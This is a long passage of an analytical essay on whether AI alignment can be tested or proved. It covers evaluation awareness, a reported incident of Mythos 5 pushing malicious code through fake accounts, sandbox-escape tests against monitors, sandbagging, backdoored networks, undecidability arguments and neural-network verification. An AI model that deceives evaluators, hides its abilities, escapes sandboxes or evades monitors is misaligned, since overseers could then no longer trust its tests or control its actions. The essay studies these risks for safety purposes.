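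If a test gave itself away as clearly as that line does, testers would see only about a fifth of the cheating that happens without the line. This result is tentative because peralice did the work in a couple of days and used the one prompt change that had looked most telling before. On a set of tasks built to tempt models into cheating, peralice also found that Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as the slightly older Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on a public benchmark task with accidental flaws, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak graders in general about as much as Opus 5.5 does. This is roughly what one would expect if the newer model had mostly become better at spotting traps.

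Other researchers have tried to remove a model's awareness that it is being tested, rather than add to it. If a model behaves well because it detects a test, it should behave worse when it no longer detects one. In 2025, Hua and colleagues reported that changing a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) can shift its outputs toward what it does in ordinary use, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*.

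But *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar method on two models and found no sign of hidden bad behavior. Suppressing the models' awareness of being tested did not increase their bias toward self-preservation. The researchers could not use the method on Claude 4.5 Haiku, the most test-aware model in their sample, which scored low on the bias. They admit they can't tell whether Haiku was restrained or hiding something.

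A null result like this also depends on whether the suppression worked, which is hard to check when a model doesn't say that it suspects a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) addresses this with a model trained to print a marker when it detects a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate a deployed model. Changing the activations worked less well than changing the prompt, so the two models in the self-preservation study may still have had some evaluation awareness.

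Even when a model behaves differently because it recognizes a test, the reason may not be a hidden plan. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that amplifying features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, inside the openly available model GPT-OSS-20b raised its evaluation awareness about as much as amplifying features related to scheming. A model might therefore behave well in tests out of sycophancy. Passing would then be no better a guide to what the model does when nobody seems to be watching than if it were scheming.

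Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests after the July incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may be better trained or more aware of being tested, and their good behavior is consistent with both explanations.

### What better tests can recover

Some tests don't depend on fooling the model, because testers can openly ask it to try its hardest to defeat the safeguards. AISI told models to try to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught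 nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

It doesn't matter if the model knows this is a test, because the test is of the sandbox and the monitor. If a model that was really trying couldn't get out, its developers could rely on the sandbox without knowing the model's goals. But it is hard to make sure that the model really tries. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, which AISI excluded from the 45% figure, and a model could also quietly hold back. Yudkowsky's item 31 applies here too, since it includes an AI's abilities among the things the AI may want to hide. At best, this kind of test shows that a system can't do much harm under given safeguards, whether or not it is aligned.

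Testers can also question many copies of a model separately, as detectives do with suspects. Honest copies should agree because they are describing the same events, so contradictions may expose lies made up on the spot, even when every copy knows it is being tested. This works less well against identical copies that reason in the same way, since they might all arrive at the same lie without communicating, or all decide to say as little as possible.

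Testers can estimate the missing number in the Bayes calculation more directly by using models with deliberate flaws. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic trained a problem into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. If testers did this with a hundred such models and missed the flaw in thirty, they would estimate $q$ at 30%, at least for flaws of that kind. The estimate might not hold for a flaw that arose during ordinary training, or for a model much better at deceiving people than the hundred tested.

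People who are less worried can also dispute the calculation's starting figure of 10%. In April 2025, Amodei wrote that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in real-world situations, although experiments with somewhat artificial training had produced models that lied. He thought the evidence was missing partly because researchers couldn't detect deceitful reasoning in models as it happened. If he is right, the lack of evidence is only a weak reason for optimism.

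A clean test record is stronger evidence when it comes from models that were too weak to hide much, because a clumsy deceiver would probably have failed some test. Such a record is evidence that the weak models' training did not produce hidden aims. To the extent that developers train newer models in the same way, it also lowers the starting probability that those models have hidden aims. A drop from 10% to 1% is far larger than the drop from passing a test that deceivers pass 99% of the time.

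Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment that affects a model everywhere and has gone unnoticed is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. The grounds are Anthropic's experience with its earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad results, the specific training the new models received, and its assessment of their alignment. Anthropic judges that each ground alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely." Together they support "very unlikely" only if they are reasonably independent, and evaluation awareness could undermine more than one of them at once. Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that this awareness is more common than it believes.

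The attack by Mythos 5 complicates the argument for both sides. The model plainly behaved badly in real circumstances, but it did so where investigators could see it, which a careful deceiver wouldn't do. This suggests that at least some of the misalignment in current models is easy to notice, though we can't learn anything from it about misalignment that nobody has found.

### Could any test ever show alignment?

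The philosopher Marcus Arvan goes much further in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He argues that neither safety tests nor interpretability research can ever reliably show that a language model is aligned. A model may face endlessly many situations, and researchers can observe only a few, so endlessly many goals will fit whatever they observe. For example, a model may have learned to tell humans the truth, or it may have learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and to lie after that. All the evidence from before that date fits both goals.

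The puzzle is older than language models. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman made up the word "grue" for things that are green if people examine them before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. That date has passed, but anyone can substitute a later one. Every emerald examined so far is then both green and grue, yet nobody concludes that emeralds may well turn blue.

If Arvan's reasoning worked, it would rule out trusting not only AI but also people, bridges and the law of gravity. A colleague's twenty years of honesty fit the hypothesis "honest until next Tuesday" just as well as "honest". But two hypotheses can fit the data equally well without being equally likely. When both predict everything seen so far, Bayes' rule does not change the ratio of their probabilities, which may have been a million to one from the start.

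The argument would also undermine Arvan's own solution. He thinks people can get adequately aligned behavior from AI only the way they get it from each other, through policing and social practices that reward good behavior and deter bad. But people would also have to learn from limited experience whether deterrence works on an AI, and the same data would fit both an AI that keeps responding to deterrents and one that stops at some later date.

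In Scientific American, he also makes a better argument, that hiding misaligned goals is the best strategy for achieving them. That gives a reason to expect an AI's behavior to change when it gains power, while there is no such reason to expect emeralds to change color. But this is the argument from deception again. Its strength depends on how likely a model is to have such goals and how well it can recognize its opportunity, not on the existence of endless interpretations. Testers could also tell the model that it is January 2 and that it now controls the power grid. A model that had learned the treacherous rule would then reveal it, unless the model realized that it was being tricked.

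Arvan has a point about untested conditions. People have centuries of experience with how other people behave when they gain power, and none with an AI that has power over humanity. This is a reason to be less confident about AI than about people, but it doesn't justify rejecting every test.

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examines when test results can single out one hypothesis about a model's alignment. The paper's theorem assumes that evaluators see a limited set of interactions, that a model's behavior can depend on clues about whether it is being tested, and that two possible models exist that behave identically in everything the evaluators see but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test within that set can tell the two models apart. This follows almost immediately from the last assumption, and Santos-Grueiro does not present it as a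 general impossibility result. Whether real training produces such pairs is a harder question.

A model can pass behavioral tests and still behave differently elsewhere if someone trains it to. Santos-Grueiro trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, that complied perfectly when a prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation, but not when the prompt conveyed the same thing implicitly. This required only ordinary training methods and no unusual capabilities. The result shows that such models are possible, but doesn't show that they are common.

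Santos-Grueiro describes an imaginary robot that has to cross a grid with pools of lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but only half of the real ones do. A robot that takes risky shortcuts only when guardrails are scarce will pass every test. Testing it on another thousand layouts with guardrails would not reveal the problem, but removing the guardrails from a few might. So the variety of tests can matter much more than their number.

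The most useful part of the paper is a limit on how differently a model can behave in tests and in real use:

$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z;R)}.$$

Here $V$ is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of behavior. $I(Z;R)$ is the amount of information that everything the model observes, $Z$, carries about which setting, $R$, it is in. If its observations carry no such information, $V$ is zero and the model must behave the same way in both settings. If its only clue is right 60% of the time, the information is about 0.02 (in units based on natural logarithms) and $V$ is at most about 0.2, so a model that never misbehaved in tests could misbehave in at most about 20% of real uses. If the clue is right 95% of the time, the formula allows almost any difference.

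Developers can act on this by making tests resemble real use more closely, for example by building them from real tasks. But the formula limits only an average over all uses. A situation that comes up once in a million real uses and never in a test hardly affects that average, yet a system might need only one such situation to do irreversible harm. Realistic tests can therefore support considerable confidence in a model's everyday honesty, but much less in what it would do in the rare situation that worries Yudkowsky most.

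## Do results on undecidability and complexity rule out a proof?

Some researchers argue that nobody could prove a powerful AI system aligned, because no general method can answer certain questions about programs. They often cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs a certain word, and not properties of how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has the property, and computer scientists call the question undecidable.

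Alignment seems to fit this description. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) considers the property of never producing harmful output and always keeping to constraints people have set. Some programs have this property, including any that stop immediately, and others don't.

Suppose a perfect verifier existed. An adversary could write a program that runs a copy of the verifier on the program's own code, then does something misaligned if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if the verdict is "misaligned". The verdict is wrong either way, so there can't be a perfect verifier.

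### One program or every program

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. It does not rule out a proof about one particular program, or a verifier that sometimes gives no answer but never certifies a bad program. Such a verifier could give no answer on the adversary's program and still certify many useful ones.

If the objection worked, Omohundro's call for provably safe systems would be hopeless. He has replied, roughly, that people don't need to verify arbitrary software because they can design their systems so that proofs about them are possible. This answers the logical point, but it doesn't much help someone who wants a proof about an existing system that nobody designed with proof in mind, such as today's language models.

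Melo and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. Developers could start with a few components proved to have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This would give them an endless supply of provably aligned systems without a universal verifier. Melo and colleagues also want every AI to be guaranteed to halt, and they explain why in an earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024). A language model stops after each answer if its developers cap the length, but an agent that calls the model in a loop might run forever and never produce a final output to judge. A counter that forces the agent to stop would fix this. Melo and colleagues add that a system may be misaligned even if its alignment is decidable.

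A system does not have to halt for us to prove something about its behavior. A traffic-light controller runs indefinitely, yet engineers can check every state it can reach and prove that it never shows green in both directions.

Melo and colleagues also propose a filter that requires no analysis of the model. A judge program examines each output and replaces any that it rejects with an approved stock reply. The combined system then provably never gives an output that the judge rejects, though the model behind the filter could still have any aims. The judge also has to recognize every bad output, and they accept that defining such a judge is the main difficulty.

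In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that limiting AI to finite, halting systems isn't enough. Boris Trakhtenbrot published a proof in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. It follows that no algorithm can certify safety across every finite configuration a system might take on. An AI that rewrites itself could move from one configuration to another, and Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite.

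Still, Gumbau Mezquita grants that a verifier can check one fixed system at one moment. Developers could therefore check each new version before running it, or build a system that accepts only changes proven safe. Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, and they are, because the system would have to reject any improvement it couldn't prove safe. But the theorem doesn't show how much usefulness the system would lose.

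Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some true statements unprovable, so some safe programs may have no proof of safety. But developers need a proof for only one good system, not for every safe program. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* draws on Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. Unpredictable behavior can still have provable limits. For example, a programmer can prove that a strong chess program makes only legal moves, even though nobody can predict every move it will make.

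### Two arguments that depend on their definitions

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. Their proof uses a program similar to the adversary's. Let $A$ be an AI system that answers whether programs stop. A programmer writes a program that runs $A$ on the program's own code, loops forever if $A$ answers that the program stops, and otherwise stops at once.

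If $A$ never makes false claims, it can't answer that the program stops, because giving that answer would make it false. So the program does stop, and anyone who assumes that $A$ makes no false claims can prove this in a few lines. A person can therefore solve a problem that $A$ can't.

Panigrahy and Sharan's proof is correct, but its conclusion sounds more alarming than it is because of how they define "safe", "trust" and "AGI". A system is "safe" if it never answers a question incorrectly, though it may decline to answer. "Trust" is the assumption that the system is safe. An "AGI" must have some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution, so a single exception disqualifies it.

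People would fail by that last standard too. Suppose someone asks Alice, who never says anything false, "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" Both "yes" and "no" would be false, so she has to stay silent. A friend who knows this can correctly say that Alice won't answer "no". Nobody would conclude that Alice lacks general intelligence. Similarly, the AI system may be able to work out that the program stops, but announcing this would make it false.

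Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of safety also has little to do with alignment as this debate uses the word. A system that always pursues what its developers intend could answer "don't know" to this puzzle without harming anyone, and a system that makes no false claims could still do a lot of harm. They prove a similar limit for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of certain answers, but they also state that looser definitions, which may be good enough in practice, could avoid the conflict. Their theorem assumes a safe and trusted system and derives what it can't do, so it isn't evidence that nobody could prove a system safe.

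The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can't fully control advanced AI and can at best hope for "Safer AI", not AI that is 100% safe. He thinks "there is no such thing as partial safety" where extinction is possible. He concentrates on what he considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves average and easy cases to future work. He accepts that a tic-tac-toe program can be fully verified.

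Yampolskiy's conclusion depends heavily on the 100% standard. No evidence meets it, since even a correct theorem leaves some chance that the proof checker has a bug or that a chip fails. A developer who lowered the chance of extinction from 10% to 0.001% would also fall short of the standard, though the reduction would matter enormously. Most people who demand proof or understanding ask for less than Yampolskiy does, and Yudkowsky asks for far less.

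Focusing on the hardest case has a similar problem. If people could control a self-improving superintelligence, they could presumably control simpler systems, but failing at the hardest case doesn't show that they would fail at the others. Yampolskiy replies that people will eventually have to face the hardest case as technology advances. He may be right, but that is a forecast about what developers will build, and no theorem about computation establishes it.

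Yampolskiy also considers it standard practice in computer science to show that a problem is solvable before investing in it, and finds that nobody has done this for AI control. But people have proved many individual programs correct since Rice's theorem showed in 1953 that the general problem of verifying programs is unsolvable. Yampolskiy also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute.

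### A finite but enormous check

A more basic reason Rice's theorem doesn't apply to real AI systems is that it concerns idealized computers with unlimited memory. If a model's inputs and outputs have a maximum length, a computer could in principle check every case, as Sahbane and colleagues' program did for its two small games. Melo and colleagues describe alignment under such limits as "decidable, though intractable".

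Suppose that a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens, which is short by current standards. The number of possible prompts is

$$(10^5)^{1000} = 10^{5000}.$$

If each of the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe had checked a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang, together they would have checked fewer than $10^{116}$. In the 2024 version of their paper, Melo and colleagues give $2^{80}$, or about $10^{24}$, as an example of a manageable number of steps, which is too few to check every five-token prompt.

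So the obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires, rather than logical impossibility. That amount depends on the method, because a proof can cover many cases at once. For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even without adding up every pair. Whether a proof about a neural network is feasible depends on how much structure a verifier can use to cover many cases together.

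### Hard in the worst case

In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete for networks made of ReLU units, which compute $\max(x, 0)$, even when the property only sets simple limits on inputs and outputs. For NP-complete problems, a solution (here, an input that breaks the property) is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

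A ReLU unit is either off, when it outputs zero, or on, when it passes its input unchanged. If a verifier fixes which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, which computers handle easily. But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, and in bad cases a verifier may have to work through an exponential number of them.

Verification appears even harder for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) studies simplified transformers in which each attention step looks up exactly one position in the text. Deciding whether two of them always give the same output is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the transformers. The result assumes no limit on input length, but real models have one. The paper still suggests trying automated verification on transformers in practice.

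These results concern the hardest members of a class. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses several of them to argue that general guarantees of alignment are unattainable, but notes that they don't make every restricted system hard to verify. Katz and colleagues' own test case, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, shows how much easier particular networks can be to verify than the hardest ones. Each network has 300 ReLU units and therefore up to $2^{300}$ patterns, about $10^{90}$. Verifying ten properties of these networks originally took between seconds and days, and some attempts never finished. At the 2026 verification competition, three programs settled all 186 questions about them, and the winner often took about two seconds per question.

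These programs calculate the range of values that each unit can take over the whole set of inputs, which often shows that a unit is always on or always off. They then split the problem into cases only where necessary, rather than trying all the patterns.

The same competition included 100 networks that encode logic puzzles of a standard NP-complete type, with up to 100 variables, and four programs solved all of them. This shows that a problem's worst case is a poor guide to how long a particular instance will take. It doesn't show that verification is easy in general, because the puzzles were random and fairly small.

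A theorem about planted flaws is harder to dismiss as a worst case. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues considered a dishonest trainer who supplies a classifier with a hidden backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's output by slightly altering the input. If secure digital signatures exist, no efficient test that only queries the classifier can find even one input where it differs from an honest version. Under a stronger cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can tell backdoored versions of certain simple networks from honest ones, even with full access to the weights and training data.

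A fast verifier that could prove a reasonable share of the honest networks free of such backdoors could also be used to detect backdoors, since it would never certify a network that had one. The theorem therefore rules out such a verifier for typical networks of this kind, not only contrived ones.

However, the result applies only if someone plants the flaw deliberately and the verifier sees just the finished network and its data. An honest developer could give the verifier more, such as a training record that shows where the random numbers came from. We have no evidence that ordinary training hides flaws this well by accident. The theorem would be more worrying if developers let untrusted AI systems train other AI systems.

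*The Alignment Trap* (2025) uses similar cryptographic tools in a more general argument. It constructs a system with a concealed trap and argues that no efficient alignment technique that preserves the system's capabilities can make it possible to rule out the trap with little computation. This is a good reason not to expect one technique to work on every conceivable system, including those built to defeat it. Developers could still succeed with a system they built to be checkable.

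### What verifiers can prove today

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports how far practical tools for proving properties of neural networks have come. The organizers run each program on comparable hardware. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a program settles it by proving the property or finding an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, settled 3,108.

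The table shows the winner's results on four sets of problems.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Time limit per problem | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | Limits on the advice for given ranges of flight conditions | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The right label for every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
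| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The right label after any change of up to 1/255 in each pixel value | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The right label after small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters, which are mostly weights, measures a network's size. Size isn't all that matters, since the winner did much better on VGG16 than on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. This is partly because transformers use more complicated operations, which make tight ranges harder to calculate. The people who set the transformer problems had also removed the images that were easy to verify. Another program reported proofs for all 200 problems, but it gave ten incorrect results elsewhere in the competition, and these problems are poorly suited to exposing a false proof.

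Following Omohundro's advice to design for proof also lowers accuracy, at least for image classifiers. The competition included problems from networks that researchers had trained to make robustness provable. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the more accurate of two such networks labeled 85% of pictures correctly, but the researchers could prove its robustness to changes of up to 2/255 on only 60%. Networks trained to withstand changes four times as large labeled about 58% correctly and were provably robust on about 35%. Ordinary networks label well over 90% of these pictures correctly.

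Language is harder to verify than images. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) explains that token sequences have no convenient equivalent of the small brightness changes that define a neighborhood around an image. Its method gives exact guarantees for the last stage of a classifier that screens prompts, but not for the language model that feeds into it. The sentence classifiers in the competition have the same limitation, because they are tiny networks that work on the output of a larger language model, which the verifier never examines.

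*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further and analyzes the whole of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It checks whether the model's prediction of the next token stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the input. At one size of change, the method certified 40% of the 50 samples. These certificates are not proofs, because the researchers chose a safety margin large enough to eliminate the false certificates they had found by sampling. A smaller margin certified 54%, but some of those certificates were wrong.

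Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but the largest open ones have a trillion parameters or more. That is over 7,000 times as many as VGG16, and over 13 million times as many as the small transformers that the competition's winner struggled to verify. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) expects that verifying individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become feasible as some of the methods scale up. The progress on the aircraft networks makes this plausible. But most of the competition's problems cover a limited range of inputs, often only those close to a single picture, and none of the properties resembles never deceiving anyone. Even if a verifier could handle a trillion parameters, someone would still have to specify that property for it to check.

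## If AI can supply the proofs, what would the theorem have to say?

For most of the history of formal verification, finding proofs took the most effort. Tegmark and Omohundro mention seL4, the core of an operating system, which people built and proved correct only "with gargantuan effort". AI is now making proofs much easier to find. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems".

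One example is the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about polytopes, the many-dimensional relatives of cubes and pyramids. According to the conjecture, the number of edges you have to follow to get from one corner to another never grows faster than some polynomial in the number of dimensions and flat sides. Mathematicians tried to settle it in an open online collaboration in 2010. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that OpenAI released a disproof on November 24, along with a proof of a conjecture that another of his collaborations had failed to settle.

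In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts admits not having looked at the disproof, but believes it because it comes with a certificate from Lean. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write mathematics in enough detail for a computer to check every step.

Four days earlier, Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean code. Nobody could read that much, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one of them took less than 28 minutes.

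People did have to read the statement of the theorem. Experts had vetted the version of the Riemann Hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that version. Without these checks, the 17 million lines could have been a correct proof of a different statement.

Such mismatches occur in AI-written Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains what readers should check before they trust such code, including the code that came with many of the 722 papers in an earlier OpenAI release. According to a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes from it, around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper resolves a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main result in its code is only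 a corollary from the paper.

### Proofs about software

AI can also write programs and prove things about them. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, describes "vericoding", in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI system writes both the program and a proof that the program meets it. The AI systems he and his colleagues tested succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, three languages that allow such proofs. The success rate for proving that existing programs meet their specifications rose from 68% to 96% in a year. AI systems have become much better at proving theorems since these 2025 results.

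A case from early 2026 involved real software. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* describes how Anthropic's Claude, with little human guidance, converted the widely used compression library zlib from the language C to Lean. The new version passed the library's existing tests. Claude then proved that

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x, \ell)) = x$$

for every compression level $\ell$ and every file $x$ smaller than about a gigabyte. In other words, you always get your file back.

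This is a strong guarantee, but two programs that return their input unchanged would also satisfy the equation. The theorem doesn't imply that the compressed file is smaller, that other people's software can open it, or that the program finishes in a reasonable time. The tests covered some of these properties. Someone who wanted proofs of all of them would have to think of each one and state it.

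The disproof of the Hirsch conjecture illustrates another gap. The conjecture mattered partly because of the simplex method, a standard way to solve planning problems, which textbooks describe as moving from corner to corner of a polytope. If some polytopes have no short path between two corners, a method that moves this way can't always be fast. But Huiberts points out that practical versions depart from the textbook description by using tricks such as slightly shifting the limits of the problem. With this change, the method provably runs in polynomial time. The smallest polytope in the disproof also has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions. The theorem is correct, but Huiberts calls the mathematical model it describes "a gross oversimplification" of the software.

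A proof of AI safety could go wrong by establishing the wrong property, or by establishing the right property for a mathematical model that doesn't resemble the world.

### How guaranteed safe AI is supposed to work

Guaranteed safe AI has a separate component for each of these problems. Suppose an AI system plans how to route electricity through a city's grid. The world model describes how current flows through the lines and how much electricity each district might draw. The specification requires that no line carry more than its rated load. The verifier tries to prove that, if the world model is right, each plan meets the specification. If it finds no proof, the plan isn't carried out and the grid falls back on a simpler routine.

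In this arrangement, the verifier doesn't have to analyze the neural network that produced the plan, which avoids most of the difficulties of verifying large networks. Even if the AI system were misaligned, a plan that passed would not overload a line.

The world model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and if feasible to err on the side of caution. It can include probabilities where engineers know them, and a range of possibilities where they don't. If $M$ is the set of possibilities that the model allows, the guarantee has the form

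$$P_m(\text{violation}) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } m \in M.$$

The verifier has shown that the probability of breaking the specification is at most $\varepsilon$ in every world the model allows. To bound that probability in the real world, we also need the probability $\delta$ that the real world isn't one of these. The overall probability of a violation is then at most $\varepsilon + \delta$.

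If the verifier proves a limit $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, but the engineers think there is a 2% chance that their model leaves out something important, they can be confident only that the risk is below about 2%. A better prover could reduce $\varepsilon$ to one in a billion, and the sum of the two terms would hardly change. AI that is very good at finding proofs therefore helps only with the smaller term, unless it also helps people build better models. Neither term covers bad outcomes that the specification permits.

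### A lock and a harmless machine

The difficulty of writing a specification depends enormously on what it is about. Compare "this lock opens only with the right key" with "this system's actions harm no one". Both look simple in symbols:

$$\forall t:\ \text{open}(t) \rightarrow \text{entered}(t) = K \qquad\qquad \forall a\,\forall p:\ \neg\,\text{harms}(a, p)$$

The formula on the left means that whenever the lock is open, someone has entered the key $K$. If the lock is electronic, "open" can stand for a signal on the wire that moves the bolt, and "entered" for the digits in the lock's memory. Everything the formula refers to is then inside the lock, so the world model is just a description of the lock's circuits and code, and a verifier can work through all their possible states.

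Even this formula needs careful wording, because a lock that never opens would satisfy it. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore specify a lock that opens if and only if someone uses a correct key. The proof doesn't cover a thief who steals the key or uses a crowbar, but these omissions are easy to see, and people have other ways to deal with forced entry.

The formula on the right means that no action $a$ harms any person $p$. All of the difficulty is in defining "harms". Dalrymple and colleagues say that this kind of specification needs formal definitions of both harm and causation, and acknowledge that neither is easy to formalize in general, although theoretical proposals exist.

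One natural definition is that an action harms you if it leaves you worse off than you would otherwise have been, but this depends on what the action is compared with. *Safeguarded AI*, in which Ammann sets out the second programme thesis of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), mentions limiting the probability of a harmful outcome compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. By that standard, a hospital system that gives its last bed to one of two patients harms neither, which seems right, because without the system neither would have a bed. But a system that detects a fire and doesn't warn anyone also harms nobody, because inaction is the baseline. If we compare with the best available action instead, the silent system does cause harm, but so does the hospital system, whichever patient it chooses.

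The formula also doesn't allow for risk. An ambulance might hit a pedestrian on its way to a patient, so a system forbidden to do anything that might harm someone could never dispatch one. The specification needs a risk threshold, and people have to decide how much risk to one person is acceptable for the benefit of another, because that can't be proved.

Even if they agree on all this, the world model still has to predict what people will do. If a system states the fatal dose of a medicine, the answer may help a nurse avoid a mistake or help someone in despair end their life. Whether it causes harm depends on who reads it, what they believe and what they do next. A proof that a system never deceives its operators would face the same difficulty.

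### Does a proof reach the world?

Andrew Dickson made this kind of objection at length in 2024. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied to him and other critics with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Dickson's main point is that proofs are about symbols, not the world. His example is NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal verification tool to show that internal flaws would not cause the onboard software to fail. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that the software would keep running if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. Eliminating that fifth would only reduce a 50% chance of failure to about 40%.

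Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but she replies that a model can be true without being exact. In the electricity example, the engineers may not know how much power a district will use at noon tomorrow, but they may be confident that it will be less than 90 megawatts. If the line to the district can carry 100, the plan is safe whatever the exact figure is. Researchers call such a model a sound over-approximation because it allows everything that could happen, along with some things that couldn't.

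This caution makes it harder for a plan to pass. A model that allows the district to draw anything up to 500 megawatts is even more likely to include the truth, but no plan would pass under it. In the extreme case, a model that allows anything to happen is certainly sound but can't be used to prove anything. So the approach works where people can find limits loose enough to be reliable and tight enough to be useful. They usually can for power lines, but it is hard to imagine what such limits would be for a person's actions after a long conversation with a very persuasive AI.

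Ammann also suggests watching for signs that the model is wrong. If a heat wave pushes demand past 90 megawatts, a monitor can detect that the observations no longer fit the model and switch to a backup controller. In one design, the verifier only has to prove that the system will stay in a condition from which the backup can recover over the next couple of steps, rather than that the AI's plan is safe indefinitely. The model then has much less to predict. But this approach requires a way back to safety, which often exists for a power grid but not after someone has published the recipe for a weapon.

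In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds complains that proponents of a world model have only moved the problem, because they must still convince him that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why they think it will or won't.

He is right that the problem moves, but the new problem can be easier to work on. Electrical engineers can read, debate and correct a model of a power grid, which they can't do with a trillion weights, and they can reuse the model with the next AI system. As Ammann notes, every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and this one at least requires people to write them down. Written assumptions can still be false, so the benefit is largest in fields where experts already know which ones are reliable.

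### Are the feared threats too complicated?

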